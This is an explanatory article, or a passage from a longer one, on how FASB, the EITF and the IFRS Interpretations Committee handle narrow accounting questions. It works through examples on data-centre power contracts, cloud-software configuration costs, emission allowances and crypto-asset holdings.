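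Investors would then depend on disclosure. CFO Dive reported that no specific disclosure requirement applied to technology companies' power purchase agreements. Leaving the contract in the example off the balance sheet with no explanation would hide a $1.2 billion spending commitment. The task force recommended better disclosure of details such as key contract terms, and the board decided to require additional annual disclosures for contracts assessed under the new test.

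### A worked example of the 70% test

FASB also decided that companies would use "a cumulative method" to check whether they meet the threshold. The example below assumes this means adding up all the power over the life of the contract, including what the company expects to take in future years. It also assumes that the company settles any surplus net. The company's data centre opens late, fills slowly, and later needs less power as equipment improves.

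| Years | Contracted (million MWh) | Delivered (million MWh) | Share in these years | Share since signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 40% | 40% |
| 3–5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% | 52% |
| 6–15 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 90% | 77% |
| 16–20 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% | 78% |
| Whole contract | 20.0 | 15.6 | 78% | 78% |

The company expects to take 78% of the power overall, so it qualifies from the first day. If it had to pass the test separately each year, it would fail in each of the first five years. Under the 90% version, it would fail overall unless the permitted net settlements covered more than half of its surplus.

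"Cumulative" could also mean a running total of past deliveries. In that case the company would not reach 70% until year 10, when it would have taken 7.1 million of 10 million megawatt-hours. This reading is less plausible because it would penalise the slow start that made companies ask for help, and because it fits poorly with a condition about what is probable. But the two readings lead to opposite results for nine years, so the final text needs to rule one out.

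Even on the more generous reading, a small change in a forecast can lead to a large reported loss. Suppose that at the end of year 10 the company cuts its estimate of future use. If it now expects to take 690,000 megawatt-hours in each of the remaining ten years, its total is 14 million, exactly 70%, and the contract still qualifies. If it expects 680,000, the total is 69.5%, so the contract no longer qualifies and the company has to start reporting it at fair value. With market prices $5 below the contract price, it would immediately report a loss of about $34 million.

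An auditor could hardly prove that 690,000 was too high. A small adjustment can therefore change the accounting for the whole deal, as it could under the 3% rule for special-purpose entities. The 70% test is otherwise harder to abuse than the 3% rule. The company must take most of the electricity or eventually admit that it did not. FASB would also put the figure into the Codification only after public comment, and would limit it to one kind of contract.

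### The 2015 change for wholesale markets

The task force had dealt with electricity and the same exception before. In many American wholesale markets, the grid operator sets a separate price at each point, or node, on the network. Suppose a company buys power at a plant where the price is $40 and needs it in a city where the price is $46. The operator charges the company the $6 difference. The company might appear to have sold its power to the operator at the plant and bought other power in the city.

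Some accountants concluded that the company had settled its contract net and could not use the exception, while others disagreed. In April 2015, FASB proposed a rule to end this disagreement (Journal of Accountancy). The proposal specified that a grid operator's use of such prices does not amount to net settlement (Accounting Today, *FASB Proposes Accounting Standards Changes for Employee Benefit Plans and Electricity Contracts*). FASB issued the final rule, ASU 2015-13, that August, and it took effect immediately (Journal of Accountancy, *FASB clarifies electricity contract scope exception*, 2015). Companies applied it only from then on (The Trusted Professional, *FASB Releases New Rules on Scope Exceptions in Electricity Markets*), so they did not have to revise past accounts.

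The 2015 rule was in substance an interpretation. Delivery still had to be probable, and the task force only explained that a particular way of charging for transmission did not stop a contract from meeting that condition. The 2026 decision changes the condition itself by allowing 30% of the power to go undelivered. An interpretation of the existing text might have settled whether a possible construction delay makes delivery improbable, but it could not have produced the 70% minimum.

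This is a good reason for the board to make the decision. It also suggests that the task force is useful for more than interpretation, since it identified the problem and narrowed the possible answers to two before the board devoted a meeting to it.

### Upkeep or a poor fit

Electricity already had special treatment for capacity contracts and for "book-outs", in which companies that owe each other power cancel the deliveries. The 2015 rule and the 70% test bring the number of adjustments for electricity to at least four. A separate FASB proposal, described in Deloitte's *FASB Proposes Targeted Improvements to the Codification* (2026), includes another, smaller change about when a company should assess whether a contract qualifies.

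Derivative accounting as a whole shows a similar pattern. Deloitte's *2.3 Scope Exceptions* lists more than a dozen kinds of contract that the rules exclude, from leases to life insurance. FASB widened one of the exceptions in September 2025, after companies complained that the rules covered research funding and bonds with interest rates linked to sustainability targets. According to Crowe's *FASB Issues Derivatives Scope Refinements*, companies questioned whether fair value was relevant for such contracts, and some deals included workarounds to avoid derivative accounting.

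A standard can have a long list of exceptions without having failed. A broad definition with exceptions makes it harder to disguise a real derivative as something else, so FASB may reasonably prefer to exempt harmless contracts one at a time. The 2015 rule was a useful change of this kind because it settled a narrow dispute without weakening the test.

The 70% rule points to an underlying problem with applying the delivery condition to electricity. The condition treats physical delivery as a sign that a company is buying for its own use. That works well for copper or wheat, because a factory that orders too much can store the rest. A company with too much electricity usually has to sell it immediately, whatever it intended when it signed the contract. Net settlement is therefore weak evidence of speculation in power markets, and companies will probably keep having trouble meeting the condition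 as new ways of buying power appear.

The IASB has faced the same difficulty with wind and solar power. PwC describes contracts in which a buyer takes a fixed share of whatever a project generates, and so may receive a lot of power when it needs little. Under the IASB's final amendments, issued in December 2024, the test is whether the buyer is a net purchaser of electricity, meaning that it buys back enough to offset the surplus it sells. This is closer to testing whether a company wants the power for itself, but it suits a surplus that varies with the weather better than one that lasts for years because a data centre never filled up.

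FASB could look at the wider issues in a research project it announced on 6 April 2026, which covers trends that include data infrastructure investments (CFO Brew, *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends*, 2026). According to CFO Dive, the project covers data centres, their financing and related contracts, and may identify improvements to existing standards. However, it is not a review of what counts as a derivative, and technology companies will have less reason to ask for such a review once they have their exception.

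## The IFRS Interpretations Committee and the cost of cloud software

FASB could give data-centre owners a 70% test because it could change the rule, whereas the IFRS Interpretations Committee usually has to work with existing rules. In 2021 the committee considered whether money spent on setting up rented software creates an asset, which mattered to almost any company moving its computer systems online. It concluded that such spending usually does not. FASB had dealt with the same costs in 2018 and let US companies treat many of them as an asset.

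### Members and tests

The trustees of the IFRS Foundation appoint the committee's 14 voting members. According to *Passing the baton* (O'Donovan and Specht, 2026), all of them have other jobs preparing, auditing or using accounts, and regulators and IASB members attend as observers. At the time of writing, Brian O'Donovan had just finished seven years on the committee, and Volker Specht, a colleague at the accounting firm KPMG, had just joined it.

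Anyone may send the committee a question about how a standard applies, and the members discuss it in public. They will pursue a change to the standards only if the question passes four tests:

- The matter has widespread effect.
- The existing standards do not give companies an adequate basis for working out the accounting.
- The committee can resolve the matter efficiently within the existing standards and the IASB's underlying concepts.
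- The matter is narrow enough to handle efficiently, but not so narrow that a change would cost more than it is worth.

The committee turns down many questions. In March 2021 it considered one about tenants who pay value added tax on their rent and cannot reclaim all of it. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRIC Update March 2021* (2021) records that the committee tentatively turned the question down because it had limited evidence that the amounts were material or that tenants accounted for them differently from one another. At the same meeting it turned down a question about warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares. That question was too narrow to be worth handling alone, and the IASB already had a larger project on the subject.

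In the April 2026 Handbook, "widespread effect" means that the transaction is common, or likely to become so, and that companies are accounting for it in different ways that make a material difference. The committee has no systematic way of measuring this. It relies on its members' experience and on staff who ask regulators, national standard-setters and others what they see. O'Donovan called this evidence "essentially anecdotal" and suggested that the committee try broader research using AI.

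### Three kinds of answer

A question that passes all four tests can lead to a formal Interpretation or to a recommendation that the IASB amend a standard. If it fails any of them, the committee explains why in an agenda decision.

| | Interpretation | Narrow amendment | Agenda decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the standards | Adds requirements without contradicting existing ones | Changes a standard | None |
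| Normal comment period | At least 90 days | At least 120 days | 60 days |
| The IASB's part | Nine of 14 members must approve | Nine of 14 members must approve | Four objections block it |
| When companies must comply | On a date set in the text | On a date set in the text | After "sufficient time" |

The committee now rarely issues Interpretations. In his seven years, O'Donovan worked on more than 70 agenda decisions and no Interpretations.

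Some agenda decisions allow more than one answer. Suppose a parent company lends money to a subsidiary that uses another currency. The loan cancels out in the group's accounts, but a currency gain or loss on it remains, and companies asked where in the income statement to show it. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRIC Update* (2026) reports that the committee found two readings of the new standard reasonable and two others unreasonable. Companies may choose either reasonable reading, because the committee did not think a clearer rule would be worth the cost of writing it.

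### Why companies must follow a decision that changes nothing

An agenda decision is formally a refusal to change the standards, but companies have to follow the explanation in it. KPMG (2025) tells Australian companies that they cannot claim to comply with the standards if they ignore an agenda decision, and O'Donovan said regulators also expect companies to follow them.

The IFRS Foundation resolves the paradox by holding that the explanation has no authority of its own. If a standard already requires a treatment and the committee only points this out, a company that departs from the explanation departs from the standard. This argument is valid as long as the committee has read the standard correctly and the standard allows only one reading. When informed people read the standard differently, the committee is in practice choosing between their readings, and companies that followed the rejected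 one have to change their accounts.

If the standard always required the treatment, a company that did something else might seem to have published wrong accounts. The Foundation avoids this implication by treating the switch as a change of accounting policy, prompted by new insight into the standard. The company then restates its earlier figures as if it had always used the new policy.

Until 2019 the committee had not told companies how quickly they had to do this. That March it added a statement that they were entitled to "sufficient time". Forvis Mazars' *Beyond the GAAP* (2019) pointed out that the committee did not define the phrase, so each company had to judge for itself. The entitlement became part of the committee's procedure in the 2020 revision of the Handbook.

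The same revision gave the IASB a formal chance to stop an agenda decision. Its members can object to the conclusion that no project is needed, or to the conclusion that the decision doesn't add to or change the standards. Four objections stop the decision, which on paper is a stricter check than the vote on an Interpretation, which can pass with five members against it. But an agenda decision goes through if members say nothing, much as an EITF consensus once stood if FASB stayed silent, whereas an Interpretation needs nine members to support it openly.

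### Seven months for a battery

A recent question about batteries shows how long the procedure takes. An electricity retailer pays a fixed fee for the use of a large battery and tells its owner when to charge and discharge it. Under the market's rules, only the owner can trade with the market operator, so the owner buys and sells the power and passes the gains and losses to the retailer. Companies asked whether the retailer has the right to nearly all the economic benefits of using the battery, which it must have for the contract to count as a lease.

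The committee published a tentative answer in September 2025, voted on the final text in March 2026 and published it in April, after the IASB did not object. It reasoned that the benefits of a battery come from its capacity to store electricity, and that the contract gives those benefits to the retailer even though the owner does the trading.

Seven months is roughly half the time FASB spent on preferred-stock dividends after the EITF's vote. The IFRS Interpretations Committee can be faster partly because it doesn't change the text of the standards. Its decisions on cloud software were even faster, each taking about four months to go from tentative to final.

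### Renting software

A company that buys software and runs it on its own computers usually records an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the software. Under "software as a service", the supplier runs the software on its own machines and the customer pays to use it over the internet. In 2018 someone asked the IFRS Interpretations Committee whether such a customer has an asset.

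The committee considered two ways a customer of cloud software might have an asset. The first was a lease, which requires the customer to have the right to decide how and for what purpose the software is used. In the contract described, the supplier kept those decisions, such as when to update the software and what hardware to run it on. The second was an intangible asset, meaning an identifiable asset without physical substance. Under IAS 38, the standard on these assets, a company controls one only if it can obtain the future benefits and restrict other people's access to them. A customer that can only log in cannot stop the supplier from selling the same access to a competitor. The committee concluded in March 2019 that the customer receives a service over the life of the contract.

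In most of the 13 letters on the draft, respondents accepted this. The problems came from the committee's answers to two further questions, about which standard would cover a software lease and how a customer would measure one. The contract described contained no lease, so neither question arose, but the committee had answered them "to be helpful", as its staff put it in the IFRS Foundation's *Customer's right to access the supplier's software hosted on the cloud* (2019). Some respondents disputed the committee's reading of the words "such as" in IAS 38. The staff conceded that one of the extra answers had raised "more questions than answers" and recommended deleting both.

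In its letter, Deloitte had also asked for a project on the cost of setting up rented software, which it said companies were accounting for in different ways. The staff replied that this was a separate question. The question reached the committee less than two years later.

### Paying to configure it

Large companies can rarely use rented software without adapting it. They pay someone to configure it, by choosing settings that suit the business, or to customise it, by changing or adding code. Accountants Daily's *Cloud computing implementation costs may impact P&L accounts for June 2021 year-ends* reported that many companies had been recording these costs as an asset.

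In March 2021 the committee concluded that the customer often could not record the cost of configuring or customising cloud software as an asset, and it published the decision in April. The committee reasoned that a customer that did not control the software did not control its settings either. Three respondents argued that the customer did control the settings. Alberta-Pacific Forest Industries, a Canadian company, wrote that no competitor could use the configuration it had paid for. The committee's staff answered in the IFRS Foundation's *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement (IAS 38)* (2021) that a customer benefits from any service it buys, and that benefiting from the configuration did not give it control of the underlying software. New code could still be an asset if the customer could use it and keep others from using it.

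If the customer has no such asset, the timing of the cost depends on who does the work. When the customer hires a separate firm, it must report the cost as that firm does the work. When it hires the software supplier, it must decide whether the configuration is "distinct" from access to the software. If it is, the customer again reports the cost as the supplier does the work. If it is not, the customer spreads the cost over the contract and records anything paid in advance as an asset called a prepayment.

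### A $10 million project

Suppose a company signs a five-year software contract and spends $10 million on configuration at the start of the first year. The table compares the possible results, in millions of dollars. The American line assumes that all the work can be recorded as an asset under FASB's rule.

| Treatment | Cost in year 1 | Cost in each of years 2–5 | Asset after year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
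| IFRS, recorded as an asset (common before 2021) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| IFRS after 2021, separate firm does the work | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| IFRS after 2021, supplier does distinct work | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| IFRS after 2021, supplier's work is not distinct | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| US GAAP | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If the company would otherwise earn $15 million in the first year, it reports either $13 million or $5 million. David Hardidge, who wrote to the committee, called it "nonsensical" that the answer could depend on who did the configuring. The staff disagreed, because each result follows from what the supplier has promised in its contract. But the committee also specified that work the supplier subcontracts counts as the supplier's own. The company might therefore be able to spread the cost of the same consultants doing the same job if it paid them through the supplier, but not if it hired them directly. A finance director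 who learns this before signing has a reason to prefer one contract over the other.

Companies also had to correct their accounting for old projects. Suppose the company hired a separate firm at the start of 2019 and changed its policy in its 2021 accounts, which show 2020 for comparison. At the start of 2020, $8 million of the cost was still on its balance sheet. The company removes that amount from its assets and retained earnings, and adds the $2 million it had charged in 2020 back to that year's profit. Profit in 2021 is also $2 million higher than under the old policy. The decision therefore hurt companies about to start a project, but for those that had recently finished one, it raised later profits and weakened the balance sheet.

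The change also affected governments. Queensland Audit Office's *Configuration or customisation costs in a cloud computing arrangement* describes how the Australian state's treasury told agencies to identify cloud costs they had recorded as assets, and to contact it if they had material amounts to write off. For companies, PwC's *Accounting for SaaS arrangements* offered model wording to explain the change to investors.

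Sources differed on when to apply the decision. Accountants Daily described it as immediately binding in Australia, where many companies would close their books in June 2021, two months after publication. Queensland Audit Office's *What governance committees need to ask about capitalising cloud computing arrangements* worked through the adjustments for accounts to June 2022. Both could be reasonable views of "sufficient time", but because the decision had no effective date, an investor comparing accounts for June 2021 could have found some companies using the new treatment and others the old one.

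### The American answer

The EITF had taken up the same problem a few years earlier, and FASB issued the EITF's answer as ASU 2018-15. According to a footnote by the committee's staff, a US customer applies the rules for software that a company develops for its own use, even though it is only renting the software. It records qualifying costs from the application development stage as an asset, then spreads them over the contract term.

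Respondents to the committee wanted IFRS companies to have the same treatment. Some argued that configuring rented software is economically similar to configuring owned software, so the accounting should match. Others feared that an immediate charge would discourage companies from using cloud services and disadvantage them against American competitors. Deloitte's *Accounting for Software as a Service cost* reported that few preparers agreed with the committee's decision, because a company benefits from the set-up for years.

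These are good arguments for the American result, but the committee could not have adopted it by interpretation. Under IAS 38 the customer needs to control an asset, and a benefit that lasts five years is not enough. The EITF did not face this limit because FASB could write the EITF's answer into the Codification. Adopting the American treatment under IFRS would have meant amending IAS 38, which several respondents asked for. The committee reported their concerns to the IASB and suggested that it consider them when it next consulted on its work plan. The committee's staff had already agreed in 2019 that the case showed "shortcomings" in the standard.

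### The objection that agenda decisions are rules

The committee had declared IAS 38 an "adequate basis" for the accounting despite the standard's admitted shortcomings. A standard can be both adequate in this sense and flawed, since a rule can be clear enough to produce an answer even if that answer is not useful. But many respondents thought the basis was inadequate. IAS 38 had no guidance on how a customer should identify the services it receives, so the committee borrowed the test of "distinct" services from IFRS 15, the revenue standard. Critics argued that needing to borrow a test proved IAS 38 had a gap, and that filling it required a project with full due process.

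The staff replied that companies must look to rules on similar issues whenever no rule fits exactly, and that this is an integral part of standards based on principles. This is a fair description of how the standards work, but it does not fully answer EY's point that a company's managers might reasonably decide that IFRS 15 did not fit, because it was written for sellers, who know more about the contract than their customers do. Under the general rule, managers judge which comparison fits best, but here the committee made that judgement for everyone with this kind of contract. Deloitte had raised a similar objection in 2018, arguing that the draft on renting software contained an interpretation and that another reading was just as acceptable.

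Five of the 19 letters on the configuration draft agreed with the committee's analysis, but people with complaints are more likely to write, so the letters don't measure general opinion. The committee kept its analysis and changed the wording only to clarify it. Thirteen of the 14 members voted for the final text, according to the IFRS Foundation's paper of the same title for the IASB (2021). The IASB then allowed it without discussion, as IAS Plus' *Maintenance and consistent application* reports.

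An agenda decision is a lighter procedure than an Interpretation, but it can also be harder on companies. An Interpretation must include an effective date and transition rules, so it could have let companies keep their existing accounting for finished projects. The committee could not offer that relief in an agenda decision, because officially it had not changed the requirements.

The Foundation's defence is that the committee consults the public on every agenda decision, that the IASB can stop one, and that companies get time to adjust. *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (IFRS Foundation, 2026) reports feedback that the 2020 reforms had made agenda decisions more effective in getting companies to apply the standards consistently. This is the Foundation's own account of the responses, and consistency was not the critics' main concern. In *IFRIC agenda decisions* (2021), O'Donovan told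 companies that the cloud decision could really improve consistency but might force them to reconsider their accounting. He later said that he had often wanted to "rewrite the annoying bits of the standard" and that the Handbook had stopped him.

### Keeping old decisions up to date

FASB writes the EITF's answers into the Codification, so a later amendment can replace them directly. Agenda decisions are not part of the standards and can become outdated when a standard changes. The 2026 Handbook therefore sets out how the IASB maintains them. The board withdraws a decision if the requirements behind it have changed, and updates the references if the same requirements have moved to a new standard. Instead of withdrawing a decision, the board can ask the committee to revise it after another round of public comment.

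The first large test is IFRS 18, a new standard on how companies present their results, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The IFRS Foundation's *Compilation of Agenda Decisions Volume 14* (2026) updates six old decisions, one from 2005, and lists three others that the IASB will withdraw when the standard takes effect. In January 2026, the IASB also postponed deciding whether to withdraw another decision, on companies that use a bank to pay their suppliers, according to the IFRS Foundation's project page.

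The IASB also does not approve everything automatically. In May 2026, for example, it deferred its decision on whether to object to the committee's answer about presenting taxes other than income tax under IFRS 18, along with updates to two older tax decisions.

New questions about IFRS 18 are still arriving. In June 2026 the committee published eight tentative decisions, seven of them on this standard. If they take as long as the battery decision did, the final versions will appear in January 2027, the month the standard takes effect. O'Donovan said he was worried about so many questions coming so late, but that the committee's due process requires it to respond to the questions people send in.

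## Emission rights and crypto-assets: correct interpretations that few wanted

The cloud-software decision still stands despite criticism. The same committee's earlier interpretation on permits to emit carbon dioxide lasted less than seven months. The IASB withdrew it in June 2005, while maintaining that it was an appropriate reading of the standards. In 2019 the committee applied one of those standards to holdings of bitcoin and similar currencies, and again its reasoning was sound but the result was unpopular.

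### Three standards for one permit

In a cap-and-trade scheme, a government limits the total emissions of a group of companies and issues allowances up to that limit. One allowance usually permits one tonne of carbon dioxide. After each year ends, every company must hand over enough allowances to cover what it emitted. The IASB's *Cover note* (2008) explains that companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare allowances to companies that cannot, so the reductions happen where they cost least.

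The European Union started the world's largest scheme of this kind in January 2005 and at first gave companies most of their allowances free. According to Haupt and Ismer (2011), in *Emissions Trading Schemes under IFRS*, EU law also required listed companies to use IFRS Accounting Standards from that year. The standards contained no rule for emission allowances. The committee, then called IFRIC, had begun work on one in 2002, and on 2 December 2004 it issued Interpretation 3. IAS Plus' *IFRIC 3 — Emission Rights (withdrawn)* lists the three standards it combined:

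- Under IAS 38, an allowance is an intangible asset. A company may keep it at cost or revalue it to the market price, but gains above cost go to equity and not to profit.
- Under IAS 20, a free allowance is a government grant. The company records the allowance at its market price on the day it arrives, and spreads the same amount over the year as income.
- Under IAS 37, a company builds up a liability as it emits. It normally measures this liability at the current market price of the allowances it will have to deliver.

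### A loss with nothing to buy

Suppose a power company receives 100,000 free allowances on 1 January, when each is worth €10. It emits exactly 100,000 tonnes during the year and never trades. By 31 December the price has risen to €15. The table shows the results in millions of euros, ignoring tax.

| | Allowances kept at cost | Allowances revalued |
|---|---|---|
| Grant income | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost of emissions | −1.5 | −1.5 |
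| Loss for the year | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gain reported in equity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Profit on delivering the allowances next spring | 0.5 | 0 |

The company has all the allowances it needs, yet it reports a loss of €500,000 because those allowances have become more valuable. If it keeps them at cost, it reverses the loss a few months later, when it uses an asset recorded at €1 million to settle a debt recorded at €1.5 million. If it revalues them, the matching gain goes to equity and never reaches profit.

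Each step follows from its own standard, but combining the steps causes a problem because IAS 37 requires a current price for the liability, while IAS 38 keeps the asset's gain out of profit.

### Opponents who accepted the reasoning

The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG) advises the European Commission on whether to adopt each new standard or interpretation into EU law. EFRAG's *IFRIC Draft Interpretation 1 Emission Rights* (2003), its preliminary comments on the committee's draft, accepted that the draft was consistent with existing standards but called the outcome inappropriate. In *EFRAG's Draft Endorsement Advice Letter on IFRIC 3*, Chauvin (2005), writing for the confederation of European employers, also agreed that the treatment conformed with all existing standards but urged the Commission not to adopt it.

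Haupt and Ismer report that only two of the more than forty letters on the draft fully supported it. Many critics thought a company should report a gain or loss only if it traded allowances or emitted more or less than its free allocation covered. The committee considered the alternative readings they suggested and concluded that its own was the only possible one.

That conclusion is open to some doubt. IAS 20 let companies record a grant of this kind at a nominal amount, such as zero, but the committee ruled this option out, as the IASB's *Reproduction of September 2005 Agenda Proposal* (2007) notes. The option would not have helped by itself, because with the allowances recorded at zero and the liability at €1.5 million, the power company would have reported a €1.5 million loss in the first year and an equal gain in the second. The committee therefore had a practical reason to exclude the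 option, but removing a choice that IAS 20 expressly gives is closer to amending the standard than interpreting it.

The committee disliked the results too. In December 2003 it asked the IASB for permission to draft an amendment to IAS 38 that would let companies measure allowances at market price and include the price changes in profit. The IASB agreed but wanted to issue the amendment with its own revision of IAS 20, later in 2004. The revision made little progress that year because the board was short of time and staff. Meanwhile companies were pressing for an answer before the European scheme began, so the committee issued the interpretation largely as drafted and promised to keep working on the amendment.

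### The withdrawal

EFRAG formally advised against adoption in May 2005. IAS Plus' *EFRAG recommends that the EC not endorse IFRIC 3* (2005) quotes its reasons, which were the two mismatches in the example. The asset and the liability were measured differently, and their gains and losses appeared in different places. The Commission then asked the IASB to postpone the interpretation. According to IAS Plus' *Report from the 20 May 2005 ARC meeting* (2005), the committee of member states that advises the Commission would decide on the matter on 8 July if the IASB refused.

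The IASB met on 22 and 23 June and withdrew Interpretation 3 with immediate effect, by twelve votes to one with one abstention. Its official explanation, in IASB (2005), was that the market for allowances was still thin and some governments had not finished handing them out, so an answer was less urgent than it had seemed. There was indeed some time left, since Interpretation 3 applied to financial years beginning on or after 1 March 2005 and a company with a calendar year would not have had to use it until 2006. But the prospect of a European rejection two weeks later was probably a stronger reason, because thin trading does not explain why the board dropped an interpretation it still considered correct instead of postponing it, as the Commission had asked.

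If the board had instead adopted the committee's amendment to IAS 38, the power company in the example would have added a €500,000 gain on its allowances to profit and broken even for the year. But if the price had reached €15 by June, the company would have reported a €250,000 profit for the first half and an equal loss for the second, because its first-half accounts would have included the gain on all 100,000 allowances but the cost of only 50,000 tonnes. EFRAG wanted to hold such gains back until the matching emissions occurred. The IASB's staff replied that these swings were real, because in June the company did own more allowances than it owed.

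The board was also planning to revise IAS 20, and under its tentative decisions a company might have had to report the whole €1 million grant as income on the day it received the allowances. The board did not want companies to change their accounting for allowances twice, so it decided to settle everything together, but it never finished that work.

### The task force that stopped earlier

The EITF had taken up the same subject in 2003, as Issue 03-14, and dropped it that year without a consensus. The IASB's 2008 paper gives three reasons. An answer might have affected the accounting for other government licences and permits. Some members feared a model in which companies reported income when they received the allowances and costs only later. American companies also did not seem to differ in how they accounted for allowances.

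The IASB's staff attributed the last point to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets. The commission had its own accounting guidelines for allowances, and the companies it regulated seem to have followed them in their published accounts too. The task force could drop the question with little consequence because the commission had in effect answered it for the main users.

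That became less true as new schemes brought in other industries. Earth Economics (2019) surveyed companies that accounted for 40% of the allowances traded in California's scheme and found that they used inconsistent methods and often did not report allowances at all. FASB had worked on the subject with the IASB, but removed it from its agenda in 2014 without a result.

### FASB's standard of 2026

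FASB issued a full standard, ASU 2026-02, on 19 May 2026. KPMG's *Environmental credits and credit obligations* (2026) reports that companies had until then borrowed from the rules on inventory, intangible assets or marketing costs. Public companies must apply the new rules to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, and other companies a year later. The standard came more than 22 years after the task force decided to stop, and public companies will not have to use it until at least 24 years after that decision.

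The standard covers carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates as well as allowances. A company records a credit as an asset only if it will probably use the credit to meet a legal obligation, sell it or otherwise transfer it. If the company buys credits to support a voluntary climate pledge, it must treat the cost as an expense immediately.

FASB removed the mismatch by linking the liability to the asset. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on the Accounting for Environmental Credit Programs* (2026) explains that a company uses the cost of the credits it holds to measure the part of its obligation they can settle. It measures any shortfall at market value, unless it will pay in cash or has already arranged to receive the missing credits. It records free credits at what it spent to obtain them, such as a registration fee, or at zero if it spent nothing.

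Under these rules the power company would record both its free allowances and its obligation at zero, and the rise in price would not affect its profit. If it emitted 110,000 tonnes, it would report a cost of €150,000 for the 10,000 allowances it still had to buy. Many of those who wrote to the committee in 2003 had asked for this result.

Under this treatment, the power company records no expense for using up allowances that it could have sold for €1.5 million. The IASB's staff had objected in 2005 that accounting only for the shortfall hides the price signal that makes cap-and-trade work. Haupt and Ismer likewise wanted accounts to show carbon dioxide as a cost of production, so they generally favoured market values.

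A small part of the old problem also remains. Suppose a company buys 10,000 credits for a voluntary pledge, charges them to expense, and later decides to use them to meet a legal obligation. It cannot count those credits when it measures the obligation. At a market price of €15, it reports a cost of €150,000 and then a gain of the same amount when it hands over the credits. KPMG notes that FASB knew such gains could arise. The board could accept this oddity in a narrow case, whereas the committee in 2004 could not keep a similar one out of the main case.

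### The IASB's unfinished project

The IASB suspended its replacement project after November 2010 to work on higher priorities, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Emissions trading schemes*. In 2015 it began a research project under a new name, "Pollutant Pricing Mechanisms". The investment magazine IPE reports that on 29 January 2025 the board put off deciding whether to make this an active project because its staff saw too little evidence of urgency to justify disrupting other work.

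The IFRS Foundation's *Pipeline projects* now lists emission allowances as one of four topics the board could take up if it has capacity before it finishes its next agenda consultation in 2028. The others are crypto-assets, operating segments and accounting under hyperinflation. In the IASB's *Work Plan* (2026), staff told the board in June 2026 that it had no capacity for a new project. More than 21 years after the withdrawal, companies using IFRS Accounting Standards still have no specific rule for emission allowances.

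### Bitcoin as an intangible asset

The IASB could also have written a rule on cryptocurrencies. In November 2018 it decided not to add them to its work plan and instead asked the committee to consider an agenda decision, according to IAS Plus' *Holdings of cryptocurrencies*. An agenda decision cannot change a standard, so this choice limited the answers the committee could give.

The IFRS Interpretations Committee's June 2019 decision, *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies*, covers digital currencies, such as Bitcoin, that use cryptography for security, that no government or other party has issued, and that give the holder no contract with anyone. These currencies fit the definition of an intangible asset in IAS 38, so a holder must treat them as intangible assets, or as inventory if it holds them for sale in the ordinary course of business. They are not financial assets, because nobody owes the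 holder anything. EY (2019) pointed out that holders could no longer apply the financial instruments standard or develop their own policy.

Suppose a company buys bitcoin for 1 million, in any currency. The bitcoin is worth 3 million at the end of the year, and the company sells it for that amount the following year. The table leaves out tax and selling costs.

| Accounting method | Value on the balance sheet at year-end | Profit in year 1 | Profit in year 2 |
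|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS, intangible asset at cost | 1 million | 0 | 2 million |
| IFRS, intangible asset revalued | 3 million | 0 | 0 |
| IFRS, inventory of a broker-trader | 3 million | 2 million | 0 |
| US GAAP before ASU 2023-08 | 1 million | 0 | 2 million |
| US GAAP under ASU 2023-08 | 3 million | 2 million | 0 |

A company that revalues its bitcoin never reports the gain in profit, even if the value triples, because the gain goes to equity and stays there. If the price falls below cost, however, the company must deduct the shortfall from profit. A company that keeps bitcoin at cost shows investors what it paid, which is of very little use for judging an asset whose price can double or halve within a year. Companies that held bitcoin as an investment disliked the decision for these reasons, and investors who wanted current values had cause to dislike it too.

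The committee could hardly have read IAS 38 in a way that avoided this. The standard dates from 1998 and describes an active market for an intangible asset as uncommon. Its rules suit patents and licences, which rarely trade. Emission allowances had exposed this weakness in 2005, and one remedy the IASB's staff listed that year would have let companies report in profit the changes in value of any qualifying intangible asset. If the board had adopted it, the 2019 decision might have given bitcoin holders the result they wanted. Cloud software later exposed a different limit of the same standard. The IFRS Foundation (2026) expects a consultation document on intangible assets in 2028.

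### The American steps

US companies had reached a harsher result by applying the American rules for intangible assets. They had to write bitcoin down whenever its price fell below the recorded amount, and could not write it up if the price recovered. Suppose a company paid $1 million for bitcoin, and its value fell to $400,000 in March but rose to $3 million by the end of the year. The company would have shown it at $400,000.

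FASB changed this in December 2023, four and a half years after the committee's agenda decision. ASU 2023-08 requires companies to measure most such assets at fair value and report gains and losses in profit. Companies had to apply it to financial years beginning after 15 December 2024 and could adopt it early.

The SEC's staff had meanwhile dealt with a related question without changing any standard. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 121, issued in March 2022, they told companies that hold crypto-assets for customers to record a liability for their duty to safeguard the assets, measured at the assets' fair value, and a matching asset. Banks generally leave securities they hold for customers off their balance sheets, but a bank holding $10 billion of customers' bitcoin would add $10 billion to both its assets and its liabilities. If its regulator required capital equal to 5% of total assets, the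 bank would need another $500 million of capital.

The staff pointed to technological and legal risks that ordinary custody does not involve, and the collapse of several crypto firms later in 2022 showed that customers could lose their assets. But the staff had issued the bulletin without asking for public comment, and critics considered it a new rule presented as an interpretation. Both houses of Congress voted to overturn it in May 2024, but President Biden vetoed the resolution. The SEC's staff withdrew the bulletin by issuing Bulletin 122 on 23 January 2025, three days after the change of administration. Companies now use the ordinary rules on uncertain losses to decide whether they have a liability.

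The committee followed the existing standards to an awkward result in Interpretation 3, while the SEC's staff arguably went beyond them in Bulletin 121 to reach the result it thought investors needed. Neither answer lasted, which suggests that following the base standard does not save an interpretation whose results are bad enough.

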